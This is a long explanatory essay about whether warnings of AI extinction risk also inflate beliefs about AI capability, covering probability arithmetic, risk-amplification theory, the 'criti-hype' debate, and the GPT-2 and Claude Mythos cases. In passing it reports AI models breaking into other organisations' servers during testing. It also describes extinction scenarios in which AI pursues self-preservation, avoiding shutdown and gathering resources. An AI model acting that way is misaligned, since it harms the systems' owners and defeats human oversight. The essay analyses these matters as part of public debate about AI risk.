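# Warning of Catastrophic AI Risk Without Inflating Beliefs About What AI Can Do

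## What a warning about AI tells its audience

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans. People worried about AI long before today's AI industry existed. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Many of the people who now give extinction warnings work at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and a few run those companies.

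In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed a one-sentence warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

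A listener can conclude from that sentence both that AI is dangerous and that it is powerful or soon will be. The signatories wrote only about the danger, and nothing in their 22 words describes what AI can do or when. But a weak technology could not put everyone's life at risk, so anyone who accepts the warning also has to accept that AI is or will become powerful. Some listeners took the statement mainly as a claim about AI's power. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Critics use the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them by treating them as dangers.

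A capability belief is what a person thinks AI can do now or will be able to do by a given date. A person's beliefs about the present and the future can easily differ. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI "could kill us all", told CNN that he was scared by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent but not by current models, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). A viewer who saw only half of the interview might well have thought he was afraid of current chatbots.

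Hype means claims that raise beliefs about a technology above what the evidence supports, so a speaker can raise people's beliefs about AI capabilities without hyping anything. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, according to ABC News. Even so, someone who thought in June that no AI model could do such a thing was wrong, and hearing about these cases made their beliefs more accurate. Someone who concluded from the same disclosures that today's models could seize every computer on earth would also think AI more capable than before, but that belief would be hyped because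 it goes beyond the evidence.

### The arithmetic behind "10 percent"

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, up to human extinction. Warnings often express it as one percentage. Underneath lie two:

chance of catastrophe by a date = chance that a capable enough system exists by then × chance of catastrophe given such a system

The ordinary rules of probability would add a term for catastrophes that AI causes in a world where no AI system is capable enough. That term is zero by definition, because "capable enough" means capable of causing the catastrophe in question.

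Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at about 10 percent. Ann thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a capable enough system will exist by then, and a 20 percent chance that such a system would cause disaster (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10). Ben puts these chances at 90 percent and 11 percent (0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099). Ben is much more confident than Ann that AI companies will build such a system, but thinks disaster is less likely if they do. A headline that gave only the 10 percent figure would hide this difference, which would matter to someone deciding whether to buy shares in an AI company.

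The headline number is the product of two chances, and neither can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the product. Someone who says 10 percent must think the system is at least 10 percent likely to arrive, and disaster at least 10 percent likely if it does. The listener has to infer the rest. One who shares Ann's view of the danger will infer even odds of arrival, and one who shares Ben's will infer near certainty. A listener who thinks even a very capable system has only a 1 percent chance of causing disaster cannot get to 10 percent, however fast the technology moves. That listener must either reconsider the danger or stop trusting the speaker.

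The date in a warning about AI matters as much as the percentage. Hinton has given odds of between one in ten and one in five that AI will drive humans extinct within a few decades, and in a BBC interview in September 2026 he still thought 10 percent was a reasonable figure. But he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps 10 or fewer, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). If he still gives about 10 percent but over a much shorter period, he is making a far stronger claim about capability than before, and a reader who compares only the percentages will miss the change. Speakers who avoid numbers also make claims about capability through their timing. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm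 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, and most of his claim about capability is in that last phrase.

A percentage also depends on which event it refers to. People in the field often use "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, but the forum essay *stop talking about p doom* objects that the term can refer to many different things with wildly different probabilities. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, separates extinction from an incident that kills, say, one percent or more of the population, which is at least about 80 million people. He thinks extinction may be vanishingly unlikely, since it would mean killing every human, and finds the lesser catastrophe a lot easier to imagine. The lesser catastrophe also requires a less capable system. A model that helps a hostile group make a pathogen might be enough, whereas most stories about extinction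 involve a system that can outwit people who are trying to stop it. So a speaker who moves from "kill millions" to "kill everyone" is usually also claiming that AI is more capable, perhaps without noticing.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes every stated p(doom) as a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief rather than a measurement or a rate calculated from past cases. The only formal requirement is that the person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar point when he dismissed Hinton's figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. Constantin (2026) reports the exchange in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

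Hinton's reply seems right about decisions, since people act on rough odds all the time. But the bus is a strange comparison, because the passenger can see it at the stop and doubts only whether it will crash. With AI, there is also doubt about whether the dangerous system will exist, and a listener who takes the comparison at face value has accepted without argument that it will.

The formula also helps define two further beliefs. Inevitability is the belief that developers will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides. This differs from thinking advanced AI is likely. Ben may hold his 90 percent because he expects governments and companies to choose to go ahead, and he would lower it if they chose otherwise, while a believer in inevitability would not. Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does, alone or with others, will change the outcome. A fatalist thinks no one can change either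 chance in the formula, whereas someone who only thinks advanced AI is inevitable can still work hard on making it safe. Both beliefs are compatible with any percentage.

### How a warning travels

Few people read a warning in its original wording. Most hear a version passed on by journalists, campaigners and friends, and the standard account of how this changes the public response is the social amplification of risk framework. It was developed in the 1980s to explain why hazards that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause huge public reactions, while others they consider serious cause hardly any. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) argues that a hazard interacts with psychology, institutions and culture in ways that strengthen or weaken the public response. Risk amplification usually means the process by which media, institutions and groups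 make a hazard seem larger or smaller than experts judge it. The paper's examples of hazards that society plays down are smoking and indoor radon.

The process begins with an event, which can be an accident, the discovery of pollution or just a report, so an extinction warning qualifies even though nothing has yet gone wrong. The public's reaction depends largely on what people think the event means for the future. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little stir beyond the victims' families, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that the operators have lost control. Kasperson and colleagues call this the signal value of an event. One of their examples is officials resigning "in conscience", which leads the public to infer that managers are concealing risks. Coxon's resignation, on the eve of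 Anthropic's expected stock-market listing, closely fits this description. It may also have been a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone insincere would have to give up a lot to do it.

Information about an event reaches people as signals. A single message can hold a fact, an inference from it, a value judgement and a symbol. In the 2023 statement, the inference is that AI could cause extinction, the judgement is that this deserves global priority, and the symbol is nuclear war. Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing symbols may be the most powerful single way to strengthen or weaken a message. They also note that people are less likely to filter out a message from independent scientists or Nobel laureates than a press release from the industry concerned. The 2023 signatories included both independent scientists and people from the industry, which may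 partly explain why audiences understood the statement so differently.

The signals then pass through "stations", which are the scientists who assess the risk, the institutions that manage it, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, public agencies, networks of friends and colleagues, and every individual recipient. At each station, people let through a fraction of the information that reaches them, decode it, use rules of thumb to draw conclusions, attach values to it, and discuss it with their peers. They then decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it, and some of them act.

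The 2023 sentence changed nearly every time it was passed on. The signatories had asked for the risk to be made a priority and had given no probability. The Center for AI Safety titled its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two risks, whereas the signatories had compared only the attention they deserve. In the New York Times, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) opened with the hedge that AI "might one day" pose an existential threat, but its headline was in the plain present tense. The editors at PopSci told readers that the group had proclaimed an "extinction crisis", a phrase that is not in the statement. Researchers use the term framing for the choice of which aspects of an issue a message puts first. All three organisations reframed the sentence, though none of them invented a fact.

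When people repeat a warning, they seem to drop its caveats more readily than its numbers. In his BBC interview, Hinton followed the 10 percent figure immediately with the remark that nobody really knows how to arrive at a sensible estimate. Zeteo repeated the figure without the remark. Experiments in which each person retells a message to the next show a similar pattern. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe one on a controversial topic in which retelling amplified the risk, and a later review of the same experiment adds that messages became shorter and less accurate over ten people. The topic was not AI, and a laboratory chain has no editors or fact-checkers, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

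Kasperson and colleagues say that how much a signal grows depends on the volume of coverage, the degree of dispute, dramatisation, and the associations that particular words carry. Surprisingly, they expect a public dispute between experts to worry people who are already afraid, rather than calm them by showing that the danger is uncertain, because it persuades them that nobody understands the hazard. By that reasoning, Huang's attack on Hinton's figure could have made some listeners more worried.

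In the last stage, effects ripple out to people and firms with no part in the original event. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which the authors thought would probably kill nobody, the utility that owned the plant was ruined and the whole industry faced stricter regulation and more public opposition. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation. In another case, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese. Rival French producers celebrated at first, but consumption of Vacherin from all makers then fell by more than a quarter. Ripples can affect sales, property values, insurance costs and the law, and the 1988 list of lasting effects on attitudes includes "social apathy", which is similar to fatalism.

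AI does not fit this pattern in one respect. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* summarises research which found that when media coverage of the risks of genetically modified food increased, people saw more risk in the food and less benefit, and their view of its benefits stayed low for at least a year after the initial coverage. Similarly, a person who hears that cheese is contaminated does not think more highly of the cheese. But a person who hears that AI could overpower humanity may well think more highly of AI, because the danger comes from its abilities. The framework tracks only how large people think a hazard is. With AI, one also has to track how capable people think it is, because that belief might rise while everything else on the list behaves as it did for reactors and cheese.

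*The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature on the framework and the two main complaints critics have made about it. One, from Steve Rayner, is that the framework assumes a correct expert estimate which society then distorts. The 1988 authors had denied that any such "true" risk exists, but their puzzle only makes sense if the experts' ranking of hazards is the yardstick, so the denial does not fully answer the objection. The objection is stronger for AI, because experts such as Hinton and Huang do not agree on an estimate. It is therefore safer to ask whether people's beliefs go beyond particular pieces of evidence, such as the disclosures of July 2026, than whether they go beyond "expert opinion".

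The other complaint is that nobody can test the framework, which would make it useful only for describing events after the fact. Its defenders reply that a framework can be useful without predicting anything. A study of the American opioid crisis in the same collection found it good for organising the history but no help in judging whether society's response had been appropriate. Here it is probably useful only as a list of places to look for changes in a message, since it doesn't predict which way a given warning will push people.

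### Three audiences

The public, investors and governments may respond differently to the same warning. Kasperson and colleagues mention research in which social media amplified a risk for some audiences while playing it down for others.

Members of the public mostly cannot affect AI development directly, but they can vote, write to representatives, or stop using a product. If an extinction warning works on them, it works as a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists who study fear appeals pay close attention to efficacy, the belief that a response works and that one can carry it out. Someone who takes in the threat but sees nothing useful to do about it may become fatalistic.

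Investors can respond to a warning by buying or selling, and they have reason to weigh the two chances in the formula differently. A capable system could earn a great deal of money, but if it causes a catastrophe, everybody's portfolio suffers, including those of people who stayed out. So an investor might hear Ben's 10 percent as encouraging and Ann's as less so. After Anthropic's stock-market listing, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarked that the new shareholders could not complain that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had failed to warn them. These shareholders clearly bought despite the warnings, but it is much harder to establish whether any of them bought because of the warnings.

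Governments can both regulate AI and build it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) records that Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026. In October, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Hinton expects states to cooperate eventually because they all want humanity to survive, and he worries mainly about whether they will do so in time. That expectation depends on officials hearing the message about danger. An official who mainly hears that AI is about to become extremely powerful may conclude that their country should build it first.

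## The view that warnings of catastrophe sell AI

Many critics of the AI industry would say that an extinction warning works as an advertisement, whatever the speaker intended, and that an official who comes away from one mainly impressed has understood it correctly. They usually call this "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes the definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), one of the fullest recent statements of the view.

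Vinsel has aimed much of his criticism at fellow critics. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objected in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology tend to study the latest "emerging" invention, which few people use yet, and neglect what hurts people now. But others soon applied his term, criti-hype, to people selling technology. Vice joked in its introduction to a podcast episode with Vinsel that the people who tell you a technology could ruin us all are selling something. By October 2026, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) was using the term to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug.

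Under Vinsel's definition, an honest outsider can commit criti-hype just by believing a sales brochure, whereas Jones's applies only to people promoting something of their own. Much of the quarrel over AI warnings comes from people switching between the two meanings.

### How a danger becomes a selling point

In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called doomerism "another kind of AI hype", because anyone who says a system is powerful enough to kill us all is telling listeners that it is very powerful. Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against AI hype. Bender thinks "doomers" and "boosters" hold nearly the same position. Both believe that AI is a single real thing, imminent and inevitable, and they disagree only about whether it will kill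 everyone or solve everyone's problems.

Many doomers reject inevitability, though. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the "if" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they want governments to stop anyone from building it. Hanna's supporting point, that doomers and boosters are often the same people, is also weaker than it sounds. She cited *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of two endings kills everyone, and said that its lead author works at OpenAI. But Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI the year before he published it.

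Seymour argues that a large language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. People describe it as having goals because that description predicts its behaviour. He thinks criti-hype depends on treating the described goal as a real cause inside the machine, as stories about extinction do when they have it give rise to new goals such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. He may be right about what models are, but it is less clear that the danger depends on it. Whether OpenAI's models "wanted" to get into Hugging Face's servers makes no difference to Hugging Face, and a model, unlike a thermostat, can look for another way in when one is blocked.

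The press then spreads the claim for free. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Karl Bode describes a week in which the newswires filled with reports that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. Anthropic had made a much weaker claim, in a post about AI that can build its own successors. It thought slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but might leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. Bode calls the coverage "a lot of free marketing" for a company that wants the public to see it as ethical and to think its software is far more capable than it is. Jones remarks that other firms would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage.

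Some evidence suggests that journalists follow the industry's lead. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a 2023 essay in New Lines Magazine, cites a Reuters Institute study of British AI coverage in which more than half of the articles were about new industry products and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk. That study covered AI news in general, not warnings. The evidence about warnings is mostly anecdotal, though some of it is good. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball recalls that when Hinton stood by the 10 percent figure on the BBC, the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complains that reporters assume the people who make the technology must know best, so they hardly ask where the numbers come from.

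By the autumn of 2026, though, the press was repeating the critics' case almost as eagerly. Fortune, Prospect and the New York Times had all published some form of it, and Zeteo ran a pair of essays, one by Soares and one by the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that tales of rogue agents "generate press and impress potential investors", and that the greater threat is the one the companies pose to the environment.

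Critics argue that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies attract investors. Their favourite example is Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which appeared in January 2026 and set out five kinds of risk, including rogue AI systems and the use of AI for mass destruction. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* describes the essay as a "pitch deck" as much as a warning. On this reading, telling people that AI is the most consequential technology in history both cautions them and gives them a reason to invest. Presenting Anthropic as the responsible developer gives them a reason to prefer it to its competitors, and saying that China is catching up lets investors feel patriotic. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell’s Teapot* includes "Yudkowskian fears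 of human extinction" among the untestable predictions that chief executives use to keep investors enthralled.

The seventeen days between Amodei's essay and the funding round are weak evidence that the warning attracted investors. Companies negotiate a $30 billion round over weeks or months, so investors had probably looked at Anthropic's revenue and models long before he published. He may have timed the essay to suit the round, or the two may be unrelated. The critics would need evidence that the warning led investors to value the company more highly.

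The inference is weaker still for ordinary customers. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation "it can surely handle some work emails", but it could easily be good at one and poor at the other. The joke does reflect how managers buy technology, which Hanna describes as fear of missing out, since no firm wants to have ignored the most powerful tool ever made. But Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, also describes AI as deeply unpopular, and a Georgetown computer science professor writing in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) thinks the chief executives' talk of danger has helped to sour the public mood. If so, the warnings that attract corporate buyers are also putting their employees off AI.

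The last part of the argument is about law. Bode thinks executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the executives themselves get to write, which would legalise surveillance and environmental damage and make life harder for smaller and foreign competitors. This is called regulatory capture. Jones explains that a law that raises everyone's costs hurts small firms most. Politicians on the American right, including Ted Cruz and JD Vance, have made similar charges.

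In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, compares AI with tobacco. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research, which became the industry's standard way to sow doubt. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies defend themselves in the opposite way, by flooding the debate with possible future risks. In his account, companies warn of danger to distract regulators, whereas in Bode's they do it to get regulation. A company could do both by welcoming rules about superintelligence while resisting rules about copyright or data centres. But critics who make both charges should say which laws they mean, or any response by the companies will seem to confirm the theory.

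### Sincere advertisements

The critics disagree about whether the people giving the warnings believe them. Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, thinks it hardly matters, because the companies are in the wrong either way. He calls the practice "doom trolling" and asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Companies that believe their warnings, he argues, must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, while those that don't are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like any other consumer business by explaining the benefits, justifying the costs and promising not to cause existential damage.

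The dilemma leaves out the companies' stated position. Seymour describes it, with some scorn, as the belief that if conscientious people do not build the technology with proper constraints, worse people will. Someone can believe both that and the warnings. The position may be self-serving or false, but it is not cynical in Newport's sense. The dilemma also overlooks that firms can go on making something they believe to be dangerous. A reader of Newport's post pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and carried on because it was profitable. A second reader replied that the oil companies did not advertise the danger. That difference is the strongest point in the critics' case, since warming the planet does not make petrol more attractive to buyers.

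The comparison with Ford's trucks fails for a related reason. Catching fire makes a truck worse, but the ability to outwit its makers may make a model better for most of the things customers want, until the model actually outwits them.

Seymour does not doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, though he wonders why Anthropic would let Hubinger, a senior employee, say publicly that the odds of extinction within a decade are above 10 percent. Ball suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth about geniuses whose inventions are too clever for the rest of us. Bode divides the doomsayers into engineers who have scared themselves with their own "algorithmic card tricks" and executives with something to sell. Serazio's claim needs the least evidence, because he holds that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" and is part of the sales pitch "intentional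 or not".

Serazio's seems the strongest form of the view, because it doesn't depend on whether the warnings are sincere. But he allows that the risks may be real, and a true warning about a powerful technology would advertise it just as well as a false one. So the fact that a warning sells AI is no evidence of whether it is accurate. Judging accuracy requires comparing what a company said its model could do with what the model then did. This is possible in two cases. In both, a company held back a particular model because of what people might do with it. Neither was an extinction warning, so they can show whether a company exaggerates the abilities of a model it already has, but not whether anyone is right about superintelligence.

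### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any passage of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on eight million web pages. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI printed a news story the model had written about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and noted that it took ten tries to get. OpenAI said that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects, and that it sometimes repeated itself or wrote about fires burning under water.

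OpenAI then said it was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. Citing "concerns about malicious applications", it withheld the full model and released a much smaller one. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work.

The headlines were less tentative. The Guardian wrote that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release", and Wired called it "too dangerous to make public", though OpenAI's post did not contain the words "too dangerous". Researchers were still scathing. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, and Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused the company of spreading fear while preventing other scientists from checking its work.

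OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original on 5 November and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized version that was already public.

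Little harm followed. The staged release was probably not the reason, since anyone who wanted a model of that size could have had the Brown version from August. OpenAI had described the model's abilities fairly, including its mistakes, such as writing about fires under water. But it overestimated how much harm this particular model would do, and the headlines exaggerated the danger further. Critics can also point out that OpenAI set up a profit-making arm a month after the announcement, and that Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. As with Amodei's essay, the dates fit the theory but don't show that the warning brought in the money.

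OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 have held up much better than its decision to withhold the model. Later, far more capable models have made machine-written spam, fake articles and impersonation routine. Some of the best evidence comes from Bender and Hanna. Hanna compares synthetic text to a toxic spill that nobody can clean up, because there is no reliable way to detect it. Bender recalls that she and her co-authors had GPT-2 and GPT-3 in mind when they wrote the 2020 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". One of their worries was that people would read such text without knowing that a machine had produced it, and OpenAI had published much the same worry a year earlier. OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it predicted the problems of later models fairly well, some three or four years early.

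### Claude Mythos, 2026

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark were OpenAI's research director and policy director when it held back GPT-2, and they later founded Anthropic with several colleagues. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to the company, Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic concluded that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws.

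Access went to members of a programme named Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. The members were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay five times the price of its best public model.

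This case fits the view that warnings are advertisements especially well, because Anthropic presented the product as too dangerous for the public while its clients included some of the richest companies in the world. The evidence was also hard to check because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish them. The figure of "thousands" was extrapolated from 198 of the model's reports that human experts had reviewed. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases, and Anthropic assumed that the remaining reports would hold up equally well.

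AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find software flaws, took the pieces of code in which Mythos had found some of its showcase flaws and gave them to eight much smaller and cheaper models. All eight spotted the most prominent flaw. This weakens the claim that only Mythos could have found it, but less than it seems to, because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and choosing the right few lines out of millions is a large part of the work. AISLE also sells a competing service, so it stood to gain if Mythos looked ordinary.

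The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own measurements within a week. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. The institute also ran it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

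People who maintain software had mixed experiences with Mythos. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single new version of its Firefox browser, whereas an earlier exercise with Opus 4.6 had found 22. Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, received a report with five "confirmed" flaws. His team accepted one, of low severity, and he concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. He still thinks AI tools are far better than older code scanners. Other AI tools had already been checking curl's code for months, so there may have been less left to find than in a browser.

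On the whole, Anthropic did not overstate what Mythos could do. Both the company's own measurement and an outside one showed a large improvement. The figure of "thousands" went beyond the published evidence, however, and the impression that only Anthropic had such a capable model did not last the month, because by the end of April the AI Security Institute had measured GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling to the public, at about the same level.

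Later events bear on the question the institute left open. The July disclosures showed that models could get into the systems of real organisations. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre did not consider the attacks novel, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

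People who took the April announcement to mean that AI was about to make hacking much easier were right within about seven months, but those who took it to mean that no computer would be safe have been wrong so far. As with GPT-2, withholding a single model did not keep the ability out of other people's hands for long. But the harm took only months to arrive in 2026, compared with years in the 2019 case. Jones wrote in early October that none of the industry's alarms about lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control had come to pass, but that was already out of date for hacking.

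### Fear without a product

The most common reply to the critics is that people feared AI long before anyone could sell it. Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI began, and Stephen Hawking was regularly giving warnings around that time. New Lines Magazine traces much of today's vocabulary to LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members worried about hostile AI when the most famous chatbots could barely hold a conversation. Serazio's opening also supports this reply, although he means it to show that the alarm is stale. He points out that the panic of 2026 repeats one from March 2023, when Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a pause in the development of more powerful systems, and that hundreds of billions of dollars have been invested since then.

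The critics know this history but interpret it differently. Seymour, drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, says that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind. On that reading, a fear that did not begin as marketing still helped to raise money and recruit staff, which is close to what Vinsel means by criti-hype. The history rules out the cruder claim, in the standfirst to Ball's article, that the industry imposed the story. Ball himself makes the more careful claim that the industry took advantage of a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines.

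People with little or nothing to sell also share the fear. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, has warned for years about superhuman AI with "preservation goals" of its own, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Nobody is entirely disinterested, and Soares and Yudkowsky are selling a book, but the theory that warnings come from sellers doesn't easily explain why some academics want the sellers to stop. Bender would answer that expertise in building these systems is not expertise in their effects on society. That is a fair point about how much weight to give Hinton's warnings, but it doesn't explain his motives for making them.

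Some of the most pointed replies come from the political left, where the sales-pitch view is most common. Eight days before Seymour's article, the same magazine published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the risks as real and the industry's concentrated power as the obstacle to managing them. David Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* in The Nation, wants readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, think that calling doomerism advertising "falls woefully short" as a way to understand AI when people are already losing jobs and visas because of it. They worry that a movement focused on proving that AI does not work will be badly prepared if it does.

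Several of the sceptics partly agree. Jones concedes that rogue AI which builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure is a serious risk, but objects that wild predictions make it harder to take that risk seriously. Marcus rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but he was glad that Coxon reported what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and thinks Coxon was in a position to do so.

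The critics have assumed more than they have shown about how listeners take these warnings, which is a separate question from why people give them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the warnings to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios reports that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm. A passenger who heard the Boeing announcement would probably want to get off the plane, not conclude that Boeing made powerful aircraft.

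## The view that the danger should be stated plainly

Some people think the public has a right to be warned about the danger of AI as plainly as possible. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that AI could cause human extinction within a decade and that he has not paid into his retirement account for ten years, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026). Not contributing is decent evidence that he believes the warning, though he could still be wrong.

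MIRI's (2024) communications strategy aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier model development worldwide. MIRI still wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI one day, but only after people know how to do so safely. Well-wishers had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, save up credibility and stick to opinions that politicians consider respectable. MIRI declined, reasoning that plenty of organisations were already bargaining and building coalitions, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version. It also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that nobody would take a step as drastic as a worldwide halt for a mild reason. In its view, legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative would kill everyone, "including their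 children".

The complaint about private agreement is a moral one. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone, but talks in public only about deepfakes, misleads listeners about what she believes even if everything she says is true. Her listeners will bear the risk too, so they have a claim to hear about it from the people who understand it best, as a patient does before an operation. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official at which Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official already held the belief they were holding back, and replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years.

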